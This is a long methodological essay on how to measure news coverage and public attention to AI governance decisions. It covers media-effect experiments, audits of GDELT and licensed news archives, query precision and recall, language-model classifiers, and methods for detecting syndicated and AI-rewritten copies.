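On the first day, Twitter posts rose by only about 5% in the typical experiment, and a few very large increases pulled up the average. In a quarter of the experiments, there were at least 16% fewer posts than on the same day of the comparison week. These drops do not mean that the articles discouraged people from posting. Twitter discussion varies for many reasons, which is why the researchers needed 35 experiments to find an average effect.

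That average is uncertain. To save money, the researchers added experiments one at a time and decided when to stop mainly by statistical significance. They checked this rule on 10,000 simulated data sets with no real effect, and it kept false positives for their main joint test within the usual 5%. But King and colleagues acknowledge that a rough confidence interval for the weekly effect would run from about zero to twice the estimate, or about 125% of a day's posts. Values near the estimate of 62.7% are the most likely.

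The page views are also a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size. King and colleagues estimate 26,720 extra views, and King's later slides give 52,223. That is one extra post for every two to four extra views, which seems very high when most readers never post about what they read. Part of the explanation may be that only some outlets shared their traffic data. Posts also prompt other posts, and 90 of a hand-checked sample of 200 were retweets.

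Other results suggest that the extra discussion came from many people, not just a few enthusiasts. On the first day, 3,287 more people than usual posted about the policy area, a rise of 23.9%. The effect was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions. The balance of opinion also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took, although this may reflect who chose to post rather than anyone changing their mind.

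### Readers who learn a fact and keep their opinions

King also helped run the experiments that give the best reason for caution about media influence. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, which bills itself as Germany's largest news portal. Visitors who agreed to take part browsed a page that looked like the normal home page but that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true news item, for example that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false version in which crime had risen. Two more groups saw the true or false item as sponsored content from a site the researchers had invented.

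Anand and colleagues ran this experiment four times in 2022 and 2023, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, with 3,251 to 4,296 participants each time. As soon as a participant clicked or scrolled to move on, the page closed and three questions appeared, one each on the fact, a related attitude and a policy.

The effect on knowledge was large. Of the people who saw the true crime story as news, 68.5% said correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. That gap of 33.3 percentage points shrank to 23.7 when the story was sponsored content. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. The pattern was the same for the other three topics.

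These results don't contradict the Twitter experiments, because people can post more about immigration without changing their views on it. But they make it hard to treat a burst of posts as a change in opinion. The knowledge result is also weaker than it looks, since the question came moments after the headline that answered it. The experiment compared true news with false news rather than with no news, so part of the gap comes from the false story misleading people. Anand and colleagues also did not ask how important people thought the issues were, so their near-zero results apply to attitudes, not public salience.

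### From policy areas to AI decisions

The experiments don't support applying the Twitter result directly to an AI governance decision. Dividing 13,166 posts by 2.94 extra articles gives about 4,500 posts per article, which would imply more than a million posts from the 240 articles about the invented company's safety policy. But the researchers never tested one article on its own, or 240, and their articles were coordinated pieces that outlets published simultaneously and promoted. A single report in a trade publication might have a third of the effect of a pack, or none.

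The size of the outlet probably matters more than the number of articles. King and colleagues looked informally at surprise stories in *The New York Times* and found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day after a story on fracking. This example was hand-picked, so it only hints at what a large outlet can do. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* helps explain why outlet size would matter. It found that unfamiliar outlets sway the people who read them about as much as mainstream ones do, but that people tend to avoid unfamiliar outlets.

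AI decisions also differ from the articles in the experiments because they are events. The White House accord of September 2026 came with a signing ceremony and statements from the president, and people could have posted about those without newspaper coverage. King and colleagues chose quiet weeks and subjects that could wait. Their estimate is closer to the effect of a few outlets publishing a feature on AI auditing in a slow week than to the effect of a government signing an accord.

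The biggest obstacle is that coverage of a named decision may mostly prompt discussion of the wider policy area. Of the 13,166 extra posts, only about 570 (roughly 4%) were on the specific subject of the articles, and the rest were about the wider area. If the pattern held for AI, three outlets reporting the invented company's change to its safety policy could prompt a lot of discussion about AI but very little about outside testing.

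A rise in posts about the specific subject is much easier to detect, though. King's slides put it at 454% on the first day and 1,666% of a day's volume over the week. Together with the 570 posts, this implies a normal volume of only about 34 posts a day. Discussion of an obscure AI rule would start from a similarly low level, so even a few hundred more posts would stand out. A rise in posts about AI in general could be hard to detect. AI was not among the 11 policy areas, and if people now post about it a million times a day (an invented figure), 13,166 more posts would be 1.3% of a day's volume, while 62.7% would be 627,000 posts. The experiments don't show whether the percentage or the absolute number would carry over.

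None of the experiments measured lasting concern. On average, page views of the commissioned articles fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth, and the effect on posts disappeared over the same period. Iyengar and colleagues showed only that the effect of their newscasts was still present a day later.

Twitter has also changed since 2014 to 2016. It is now X, and researchers can no longer count on access to every public post. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents a decline in news on Facebook as well. The same three articles might now reach fewer people through their feeds, or reach them through someone else's video. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, tested creators instead of news outlets and measured the salience of progressive issues, among other outcomes.

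Researchers can still experiment on today's social media platforms without the companies' help by changing the order of posts in volunteers' feeds. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains the method, drawing on an experiment with 1,256 people on X. Seeing more antidemocratic posts made participants more hostile to the other party. Researchers could use the same method to move posts about a particular AI law up some feeds and down others, then survey both groups a month later to find out whether they had heard of the law.

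## Audits of news databases and search queries

The Twitter experiments could count posts in the full stream of public tweets, but nobody has an equivalent record of the news. A count of articles about an AI law includes only what one query found in one database. To check for errors in the database and the query, auditors compare databases with each other or read the articles behind a sample of records. They have found large errors, which distort counts of small stories much more than counts of big ones.

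### Checking event records by hand

Most audits of GDELT concern protests, because other organisations keep independent lists of protests. *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) compared GDELT with two such lists for Latin America. One was ICEWS, a similar automated database maintained by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The other was compiled by hand from news reports by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. If all three sources recorded the same protests, their counts should rise and fall together. The correlation with the hand-made list was only .222 for GDELT and .229 for ICEWS. The correlation between GDELT and ICEWS was slightly higher, at .317.

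Agreement improved for weekly or monthly totals, for countries such as Brazil that the Western press covers often, and during surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014.

Wang and colleagues checked the links in GDELT's protest records. Of 431,549 records up to July 2014, 344,481 had a working link. Filtering these by keyword and date and merging duplicates left 113,932, and a trained classifier judged 49.5% of those to describe actual protests. They conclude that 21% of the valid links led to a true protest. Multiplying the steps gives about 16%, so the 21% may count each web address once. ICEWS did better, with actual protests making up about 80% of its records that passed the keyword filter.

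Other comparisons have been more favorable to GDELT. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) cites a rank correlation of .80 between GDELT and a hand-coded list of protests from *The New York Times*, and a correlation of .84 between GDELT and ICEWS for daily protests in Egypt during a year of upheaval. The Egyptian figure fits Wang and colleagues' finding that databases agree best when a lot is happening.

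These audits test event coding, which is a different task from counting articles on a topic. GDELT's event software breaks a sentence into who did what to whom, and picks the action from a fixed list designed mainly for conflict and diplomacy. It has to get the participants, action, place and date right, and it can create a new record from a sentence recalling an old protest. A topic count only requires each article to be about the topic, so the 21% figure doesn't mean that four in five results of a search for the AI Act would be irrelevant. Faults in the underlying collection of articles, such as duplicates, dead links and changing sources, affect topic counts too.

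GDELT also tags whole articles with themes, which is closer to topic counting. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) cites a check of 100 random articles in which the software tended to assign themes even when none were present. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to search article text where possible instead of relying on the tags.

The most recent hand check of GDELT's event records is in *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (Hong, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Three reviewers each compared 400 records from 2021 with their source articles and judged whether GDELT had the participants and type of event right. The records were correct about 56% of the time for articles in English and 53% for other languages, even though the reviewers accepted incomplete entries as correct. Only one person judged each record,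 so the study doesn't measure how often two reviewers would have disagreed.

### From 379,747 records to 3,564

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted a list of the largest protests in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2020, and hoped to take it from GDELT. They report how many events were left after each step:

| Step | Events left |
|---|---|
| GDELT records a protest in one of the six countries | 379,747 |
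| At least eight articles mention the event | about 146,500 |
| A trained classifier labels the event a protest | 91,721 |
| At least eleven articles mention the event | 6,190 |
| A person reads the coverage and confirms a protest | 3,564 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the original records remain, but this is not an error rate, because two of the steps removed events for having too little coverage. A better guide to the error rate is a random sample of 1,000 events that four coders checked at the start, of which they confirmed 448 (45%). This is more than double the 21% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things, since Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed an event if any of its articles described it.

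Many of the false records contained no reference to protest. In others the software had chosen the wrong country, and it assigned many Hong Kong protests to the UK. Hoffmann and colleagues first tried to screen out false records using GDELT's own fields, such as tone, location and number of articles, but no classifier could do it reliably. They succeeded only after fetching the articles and counting protest-related words in the text. An analyst who uses GDELT's table without reading the articles therefore has little chance of separating accurate records from false ones.

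### Which outlets are in the database

Two databases can differ widely in the articles they hold. In *Two Tales of the World*, Kwak and An (2016) collected everything that GDELT and Event Registry indexed on the first day of each month from March to December 2015. GDELT had more articles on all ten days, from 2.26 times as many in May to 6.43 times as many in June. A raw count of articles about a decision could therefore have been six times higher in GDELT than in Event Registry on the same day.

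The databases also differed in which websites they covered. GDELT had articles from 63,268 websites and Event Registry from 20,754, but only 13,867 were in both. GDELT lacked a third of Event Registry's sites, and Event Registry lacked 40.3% of the most prolific tenth of GDELT's sites. Dividing by the total number of articles in a database corrects for its size but not for missing outlets.

Kwak and An also found that the two databases ranked countries similarly by the number of articles mentioning them, with a correlation of .867. Broad comparisons may therefore hold across databases even when individual counts differ. A count of articles about AI in general is probably more consistent across databases than a count of articles about one company's safety policy.

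In both collections, the most prolific tenth of sites also supplied most of the articles, 77.5% in Event Registry and 79.2% in GDELT. Among GDELT's 100 most prolific sites, the number of articles had almost no relation to web traffic (a correlation of −.009). A site that posts hundreds of items a day can therefore dominate a count without having many readers.

Event Registry covered only 14 languages in 2015 and now covers more than 60, so these ratios are out of date. More recently, El Ouadi and Beskow compared GDELT with Common Crawl News for the first half of 2023. GDELT had 96.4 million articles and Common Crawl News had 103.9 million, but they shared only 4,626 sites. The 5.4% overlap comes from this count and is probably too low. In the lists of top sites, many of Common Crawl's addresses begin with "www." and none of GDELT's do. All six sites in both top hundreds have addresses without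 "www." If the comparison treated www.example.com and example.com as different sites, it would have missed many shared outlets.

El Ouadi and Beskow also found many pages in Common Crawl News that few people would call news, including more than 92,000 from the shoe company Nike and nearly 20,000 from Reddit. Pages like these inflate the total that researchers use to calculate a share of coverage.

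A database can also include an outlet but miss many of its articles. Hong and colleagues found that GDELT included 94.4% of the 500 most visited news sites. But Klimin recovered 14,437 articles from web archives for the week of 2 to 8 June 2025, all from sites that GDELT regularly covers, and found only 41% of them in GDELT. The test counted only exact matches of web addresses, so some of the rest may have been in GDELT under slightly different addresses.

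### What the licensed archives leave out

Paid archives can also lack major outlets. In *Evaluation of six news aggregator databases*, Gilbert, Kim and colleagues used information from 2023 to compare six archives that American university libraries commonly buy. Only Factiva had the full text of all ten of the highest-circulation US newspapers. ProQuest's U.S. Newsstream had nine. *The Wall Street Journal* was in only two of the six.

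The gaps were wider for local papers. Of 25 large regional dailies, Factiva had current full text for 24, Access World News for 20, U.S. Newsstream for 10 and Nexis Uni for 7. A researcher who used Nexis Uni to check whether a state's AI law reached local readers would miss most of these dailies.

Nexis Uni had the *Los Angeles Times* only for the most recent six months, which can create a false trend. Someone who searched in December for a whole year's articles about a California AI bill would find none from the paper before June. The count would rise in the summer regardless of what happened in the legislature. Repeating the search a year later would find none of the same articles from the paper, because the archive would have dropped them.

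Online-only outlets are often absent too. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2020 study that looked for 47 outlets with no print origins and found content from only 14 in the four major archives. This matters for AI policy because many of the reporters who would notice an edit to a company's safety policy probably work for online technology publications.

Archive owners also renegotiate contracts with publishers, so they add and drop titles without notice. Two people searching Factiva on the same day may get different results, because some users can change settings for everyone at their institution, according to research cited by Gilbert and colleagues. Researchers who want others to be able to check a count therefore have to publish the exact query, list of sources and search date.

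### Sources that change and links that die

The free databases change as well. Wang and colleagues note that GDELT has added sources without fully explaining how, so it is hard to know what a spike in its data means. Media Cloud's changes are better documented. Bermejo and colleagues report that it began indexing a European list of sources in 2013 and added a large batch from a news directory in 2017. They are unsure why its volume has fallen since 2022, but suggest that more sites may be blocking automated collection in response to generative AI, or that fewer may be publishing the feeds Media Cloud uses to find new stories. Only about half of the nearly 150,000 feeds it tracks return valid data.

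Changes in which outlets a database collects affect comparisons over time. If a database added 500 trade publications between two versions of a company's safety policy, the second version could appear to get more attention for that reason alone. The simplest remedy is to count only articles from outlets that the database collected throughout the period. This leaves out new outlets, but it makes the two counts comparable.

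Dead links can make it hard to go back and read the articles behind a count. In October 2026, Klimin tried to fetch 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had linked to between 2020 and 2025. About 54% of the attempts failed because the page was gone or blocked, or had no usable text. After Klimin removed duplicates and pages in other languages, 33.5% of the articles were left, ranging from 27% for 2020 to 43% for 2025.

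Hoffmann and colleagues had far less trouble, failing to find a readable article for fewer than 3% of their events. This was partly because they also searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. Their events were also heavily covered, and one surviving article was enough to check each of them. If only two outlets reported a company's policy change, losing both links would make it impossible to confirm that the coverage existed. Researchers can avoid this by saving the articles, or at least their headlines and opening paragraphs, when they first run the search.

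If the outlets that report most closely on AI policy are behind paywalls, a free database will undercount the most relevant coverage. Klimin's failed downloads include pages that refused access, so a hand-checked sample of GDELT articles would also over-represent sites that are free and still online.

### Language and translation

An English query in a multilingual database finds mainly English articles unless the database translates the others. GDELT machine-translates articles and then codes the English version. This works for an article's broad subject but less well for names. German newspapers may call the AI Act the "KI-Verordnung" or "KI-Gesetz", which translate literally as "AI regulation" and "AI law". Neither translation would match a search for "AI Act".

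Klimin's test gives a rough idea of how much translation adds to the error. He wrote software to imitate GDELT's processing and compared its scores for the emotional tone of articles with GDELT's own. The average difference was 1.79 points for English articles. For translated articles, it ranged from 2.10 points for Spanish to 2.64 for Chinese, although the samples also differed in other ways.

Media Cloud keeps articles in their original language, so researchers have to write a separate query for each language. About 44% of its stories are in English. It also holds stories in Chinese and Japanese, but Bermejo and colleagues explain that it doesn't actively support searches in languages with logographic writing. A search in Chinese for a new rule from Beijing could therefore find little or nothing even if the archive held hundreds of articles about it.

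### Measuring a query

Even a perfect database would give the wrong count if the query were poor. *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), by Stryker and colleagues, sets out a way to evaluate search phrases, using news about cancer as its example. It complains that researchers who use databases have largely ignored sampling error, and proposes judging a phrase by its recall and precision:

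Precision = relevant articles matched / all articles matched

Recall = relevant articles matched / all relevant articles in the database

The researcher's query about the invented company that made outside testing optional matched 240 articles. To estimate precision, the researcher reads a random sample of 60 and finds that 48 describe the policy change. The estimated precision is 48/60, or .80, so about 192 of the 240 articles are relevant.

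Recall takes more work because it depends on articles that the query missed. The researcher runs a broader search, for the company's name alone, which finds the same 240 articles and 1,000 others. In a random 100 of those others, 8 turn out to describe the change in different words. That implies about 80 missed articles among the 1,000, so recall is 192/(192 + 80), or .71. The corrected count is:

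matches × precision / recall = 240 × .80 / .71 ≈ 272

The original count of 240 was close only because 48 irrelevant articles partly made up for 80 missing ones. The correction is also uncertain. With 8 relevant articles in a sample of 100, the original search plausibly missed between about 40 and 150 articles, which puts recall between .56 and .82. Recall may be lower still, because even the broader search misses articles that never name the company.

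Two careful readers could also disagree about whether an article that only mentions the policy change in passing is relevant. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rules by having several coders judge the same 100 events. The coders' agreement was .896, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A study of AI coverage should report agreement between coders, since a precision of .80 means little if another reader's judgments would have given .60.

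Whether low precision or low recall does more harm depends on how the search results will be used. Hoffmann and colleagues favoured recall when they tuned their classifier, because coders would later remove the false records but could not recover the missing ones. Low precision does more harm when someone publishes a raw count without reading the articles, because the false records stay in the count. Recall matters more for a claim that nobody covered a decision, because a few missed articles would make the claim false.

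An imperfect query can still be useful for comparisons if its error rates stay roughly constant. If a query misses 30% of relevant articles every week, the weekly counts still show whether coverage rose or fell. But error rates often change when the query tracks a named AI decision.

### Decisions that articles do not name

Reporters have little reason to use the official name of an AI governance decision. Most newspaper readers would not recognize "Preparedness Framework", so a reporter might write that OpenAI had "loosened its safety rules". A query for the official name would then find mostly articles from the trade press and policy specialists, and miss the articles for a general audience, which are the best evidence that the decision reached the public.

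The wording can also change as the story develops. Journalists may describe a new agreement in several ways during its first two days and settle on one name later. A query built afterwards from the settled name will undercount those first days, when coverage is usually heaviest, and the graph would show interest building slowly when it had peaked at once. Reading a sample from each day, instead of one sample from the whole period, would reveal the undercount.

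Other names are too common to search for alone. The World Health Organization has a Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, so a search for "preparedness framework" without "OpenAI" returns articles about flu. "Accord" is a Honda car and the ordinary French word for an agreement, so it is nearly useless as a search term in a multilingual database. Adding "White House" and "AI" removes most of the irrelevant results, but also articles that say "the administration" and "artificial intelligence" instead.

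Hoffmann and colleagues' list of protest words shows how easily a search can match irrelevant articles. It includes "march", "strike", "mass" and "campaign", and they converted all text to lower case before counting, so an article that mentions the month of March would count as a match. They could tolerate such false matches because the word count was only one of several inputs to a classifier. In a study that only counted matching articles, they would create a false rise in protest coverage every spring.

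Searching for a company in GDELT's list of organisations is no more reliable than searching the text. Klimin's software found only 36% of the organisations that GDELT had recorded in the same articles, and GDELT had recorded only 49% of those that his software found. These figures do not show which program was wrong, and some articles had changed since GDELT processed them. Still, a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that an article does not mention it.

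Researchers can usually write a better query by first browsing outlets directly for 20 or 30 reports of the decision, then covering the descriptions those reports use. They should keep some of the reports aside for testing, because testing the query on the reports used to write it would overstate how well it works.

### Language models as classifiers

Researchers can use a language model to answer a written question about each article, such as whether it reports that the company made outside testing optional. The model can recognise paraphrases that a keyword list would miss, but it can only classify articles that the search has already found. Adding a model to a narrow query therefore improves precision but not recall. To improve recall, the researcher has to search broadly, for example by company name alone, and use the model to filter the results.

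The model's error rates limit how broad the search can be. Suppose a model correctly accepts 95% of relevant articles and wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant ones (invented rates). Among the 1,240 articles that name the invented company, of which 272 are relevant, it would accept 258 relevant articles and 19 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 93%. If the researcher instead gave it all 60,000 AI articles from that week, its error rates would be the same, but it would accept about 1,195 irrelevant articles along with the same 258 relevant ones, and precision would fall to 18%.

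Precision can also fall because the new articles are harder to classify. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a classifier, a much simpler program than a language model, that had a precision of 74% and a recall of 83% in testing. When they applied it to the most heavily covered events, its precision fell to 57.6%, as coders confirmed 3,564 of the 6,190 events it had labelled as protests.

Published error rates are not enough to predict how well a language model would do on AI policy news. The roughly 45% error that Hong and colleagues measured comes from GDELT's dictionary-based coding, which uses older technology on a harder task. Klimin describes K-N-GDELT, a proposed replacement for GDELT that combines dictionaries with large language models, but notes that the December 2025 proposal includes no measurement of its accuracy. A researcher using a model on AI coverage should therefore measure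 its errors on a few hundred of the actual articles, including some the model rejected.

Bermejo and colleagues used a language model more cautiously when they sorted 167 academic papers by subject. The model suggested three labels for each paper, and the team reviewed every suggestion, kept the best two, and refined them where necessary. Reviewing every label is practical for 167 papers, but with 60,000 articles people can check only a sample. Researchers also have to record which version of the model they used and keep using it, because an update partway through a study could change the count even if the coverage stayed the same.

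## Syndicated and copied articles

A search with perfect precision and recall can still overstate how many newsrooms took an interest in a decision, because outlets buy, share and reprint one another's text. In the invented example, suppose the query made no errors and all 240 articles describe the company's decision to make outside testing optional. Suppose also that 150 of them reprint one of two news agency stories, 40 reprint a press release from a campaign group that opposes the change, and reporters wrote the other 50 separately. The 240 records then contain 52 distinct journalistic texts: the 50 separate articles and the two agency stories.

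### How one text becomes many records

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English articles from Common Crawl News, dated 2017 to 2019, and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many of the copies.

To see why the texts matched, the researchers examined 150 of the pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same agency story. In 40, two titles with the same owner had shared an article. Another 22 involved different licensed material, such as columns and stories from a public radio network. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, and in one an aggregator had republished another outlet's work. In the remaining 27 pairs, the pages shared only login notices, paywall messages or report templates, so they were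 not copies. An AI assistant drafted these labels and two of the researchers checked some of them blind, so the proportions are approximate.

Shared ownership can make outlets behave almost like one. Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues (2016), in *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers*, studied Dutch political news and the national news agency, ANP. Three of the newspapers shared an owner, which had put one editorial board in charge of their general online news. Their websites drew on the same ANP stories more than 90% of the time.

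An outlet can also repeat its own reporting. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) uses everything that 86 French media outlets published online in 2013. Half of the outlets that covered a given event published at least two documents about it, some of which were updates of an earlier article. Some outlets also posted agency stories automatically, so an editor may never have looked at a particular story.

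### How much of the news is copied

*The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared 247,161 Dutch news articles from 2014 with every story the news agency ANP released that year. It counted an article as agency-based if its wording was very similar to an ANP story from the same day or the two days before. By this measure, 68% of online articles and 23% of print articles were agency-based. The rate was 75% at Nu.nl, the largest online-only news site. In print, it was 48% at the free newspaper *Metro*, 16% at *de Volkskrant* and 12% at *De Telegraaf*. The online rates for *de Volkskrant* and *De Telegraaf* are probably too high, because the study could collect only their articles outside the paywall.

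Welbers and colleagues found similar rates for political news in 2013. On the websites of four newspapers that subscribed to ANP, between 50% and 75% of the articles were full or partial copies of its stories, compared with about 9% in print.

In France, Cagé and colleagues measured how much text outlets copied. Only 32.6% of the text in stories that several outlets covered was original. Their method does not detect reworded copying, so it understates how common copying was. But if ten outlets reproduced the same government statement, nine of them would appear to have copied the first, which overstates copying between outlets.

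These rates vary too much, and most are too old, to apply to AI news today. But they suggest that a web corpus will contain far more copies than a print archive, and that the rate depends on which outlets the corpus includes.

Counting the articles that credit a news agency is a poor way to measure how much coverage comes from agencies. Welbers and colleagues cite a study of five British newspapers in which about 1% of articles credited an agency, although more than half of the news could be traced to one. In the Dutch data, *De Telegraaf* never credited the news agency ANP, while *Metro* did so in more than 90% of its agency-based articles.

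Mainstream newsrooms seem to reprint press releases much less often. Boumans and colleagues describe a related study of Dutch coverage of organisations, in which only 3 of 19,985 newspaper articles replicated one of the organisations' releases. The 40 reprints in the invented example would more likely come from a free web database that also collects sites that carry releases as a paid service. Companies pay the distributor PR Newswire to spread announcements this way.

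### Archives that drop agency copy

Some archives remove these repeats before a researcher sees them. David A. Weaver and Bruce Bimber (2008) searched LexisNexis and Google News for nanotechnology stories published between January 2006 and August 2007. LexisNexis missed more than half of the stories in major newspapers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines*. It kept the agencies' own versions but left agency stories out of its record of what each newspaper had printed. Google News was the better source until September 2007, when it too stopped showing the duplicates.

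The Dutch newspapers in LexisNexis evidently included agency copy, because Boumans and colleagues used that archive to find that nearly half of *Metro*'s print articles came from ANP. The practice may also have changed since 2008. A researcher can check by searching for the opening sentence of a known agency story and counting the newspapers in the results.

An archive that kept only one copy of each agency story would hold at most 92 of the invented articles: the two agency stories, the 40 reprints of the press release and the 50 separate reports. A researcher using it would report less than half as much coverage as one whose archive kept all 240.

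### Matching five-word sequences

The standard way to find copies is to compare short runs of words:

1. Remove menus, login notices and other text that appears on many pages of a site.
2. Split each article into overlapping five-word sequences. "The company made outside testing optional" has six words and gives two sequences, one starting at "The" and one at "company".
3. For each pair of articles, divide the number of sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. This ratio is called Jaccard similarity.
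4. Treat every pair above a chosen threshold as copies, and join linked pairs into chains.

A 600-word agency story has 596 five-word sequences, assuming that none repeats. If a newspaper prints only the first 400 words, its version has 396 sequences, all of which are also in the original. The similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two versions combined, which is 396/596, or .66. With a threshold of .80, the program would treat the shortened version as a separate article. The newspaper would have to print at least the first 481 words for the program to detect the copy.

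Containment avoids this problem by dividing the overlap by the smaller set. Here that is 396/396, or 1.0, which correctly shows that the newspaper added nothing. But containment can also link articles that aren't copies. If a 1,500-word investigation quotes a company's 100-word statement in full, and another site publishes only the statement, containment is again 1.0 even though the investigation is original. The pair's Jaccard similarity is about .06. Researchers who use containment should also check how much of the longer article the shared passage makes up.

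Metales and colleagues used a Jaccard threshold of .6 and compared only the first 2,000 characters of each article, roughly 330 words. On that test, the 400-word version would match the original perfectly. Comparing only the beginning works because editors usually cut from the end, but it can miss agency text that follows a locally written opening. When they also compared the last 2,000 characters, the share of articles with a near-copy rose from 18.9% to 20.0%, but some of the extra links were false matches between standard closing notices.

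Comparing every pair of the 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. Programs usually avoid this by reducing each article to a short numerical fingerprint and comparing only articles whose fingerprints suggest a match. Metales and colleagues used MinHash, with 64 numbers per article. The share of those numbers that match between two articles estimates their Jaccard similarity. For a pair at .66, the estimate would typically be off by about .06, so a borderline copy could fall on either side of the threshold by chance.

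Removing standard page text matters more than the exact threshold. All 27 false matches in the labelled sample came from such text. After Metales and colleagues deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, precision rose from .82 to .97, but 7 real copies were no longer detected. Moving the threshold from .5 to .7 lowered the share of articles in chains only from 19.9% to 17.4%.

### Copies in new words

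When similarity is measured by shared five-word sequences, changing one word in the middle of an article breaks the five sequences that contain it. Changing every fifth word breaks every sequence in the article, so a rewrite could keep four-fifths of the original wording and still have a similarity of zero.

Metales and colleagues tested this on 200 articles. They first edited each one as a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these to their originals. Then they had three language models each reword the articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites.

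Metales and colleagues then tried comparing names and figures instead of wording. The test calculates what share of the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers in the later article are missing from the earlier one. A low share suggests a copy, because independent reporters usually find other witnesses or figures. The median share was .21 for one model's rewrites and .68 for 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. With a cut-off of .4, the test caught 91% of those rewrites and wrongly flagged one of the independent pairs. When they told the model to add invented details, the test caught 74%.

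The test was much worse at detecting rewrites by people. Of 63 pairs of real articles that came from the same source, such as an agency story or interview, it detected only 17%. Journalists usually add new names and figures, so such an article may not count as a copy. Researchers have to decide how much new reporting makes an article distinct before choosing a method to detect copies.

It is unclear how much news is machine-rewritten. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, found that about 9% were partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local outlets. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that language models rewrote or revised about 2.5% of a sample of Turkish news from 2023 to 2026. The studies used different detectors, and an AI-written article is not necessarily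 a copy.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has identified 3,006 sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated material and says that 300 to 500 new ones appear each month. It finds them with Pangram Labs' detector, which the American newspaper study also used, so any systematic error in the detector would affect both results. Pangram also reports in Aerts (2026), *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, that 48% of PR Newswire releases in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, roughly double the rate a year earlier.

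Two cases show how this can affect an article count. One AI-assisted reporter at the business site Quartz was writing more than 50 stories a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). At that rate, the reporter would produce more articles in a week than the 240 about the invented company. In April 2026 the company Nota closed eleven AI-written local news sites after journalists recognised their own reporting on them (Kalau, 2026, *Nota shut its eleven-site AI local news network in 2026*). Nota had chosen counties with little or no local news, so a database that included its sites would have shown local coverage where few or no reporters were working.

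### Embeddings and story clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing these lists, usually by cosine similarity, can link a paraphrase or a translation to its source even when the wording differs.

*Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare sentences in English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. It reports reuse in 52% of the Slovenian agency's articles, although the 387 matched articles it lists out of 1,037 would be 37%. Only 4.4% of the matches were between two single sentences. Most joined or divided material from several sentences, which a word-matching program would mostly miss. The paper also found that sentences with different meanings could score above its threshold, so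 some of the matches may be independent sentences about the same event.

The main weakness of embeddings for finding copies is that separately written articles about the same event, such as a signing ceremony, will have very similar meanings. Metales and colleagues tested several embedding models, setting each to flag 5% of a comparison set of other reports, most of them separately written. At that setting, the best model caught 75% of the AI rewrites, while comparing names and figures caught 91%.

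In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated AI rewriting of 104,761 Danish articles. In one set of simulations, GPT-4o's rewrites had an average similarity of .914 to their source articles but .731 to other articles on the same subject, compared with .769 among human-written articles. A researcher who measured diversity by similarity could therefore conclude that coverage had become more diverse when nobody had done any more reporting. Rewrites by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also left out names at more than twice the rate of human adaptations.

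Embeddings are better suited to building story clusters, which should group independent reports of the same event. Simpler measures can also work. Welbers and colleagues compared the nouns and names in each article's headline and first five sentences, giving more weight to rare words. When they checked the scores against human judgments, a similarity above .4 usually meant that two articles covered the same event, and a similarity above .7 usually meant that one copied the other. Those cut-offs apply only to their measure and their Dutch articles, so a study of AI coverage would have to set its own.

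The rules that define a cluster also affect which decisions appear in the results. Cagé and colleagues closed a cluster after a day without new articles and kept only clusters with more than ten documents from at least two outlets. Their clusters averaged 34 documents from 15 outlets but left out two-thirds of all documents, many of them local news. Under these rules, a company policy change with eight articles would be excluded, and a follow-up report three days after a burst of coverage would start a new cluster. The OECD's cluster-based dashboards depend on similar choices.

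### Which unit to count

Removing copies makes sense when counting how many newsrooms investigated a decision, but less sense when measuring public debate, because each reprint can reach people who would not have seen the original.

Suppose that each agency reprint about the invented company gets 1,000 views, each reprint of the press release 50, and each separately written article 2,000. Agency reprints then account for 150,000 of the 252,000 total views, or about 60%. Removing them would exclude most of the views, even though each separately written article gets twice as many views as an agency reprint.

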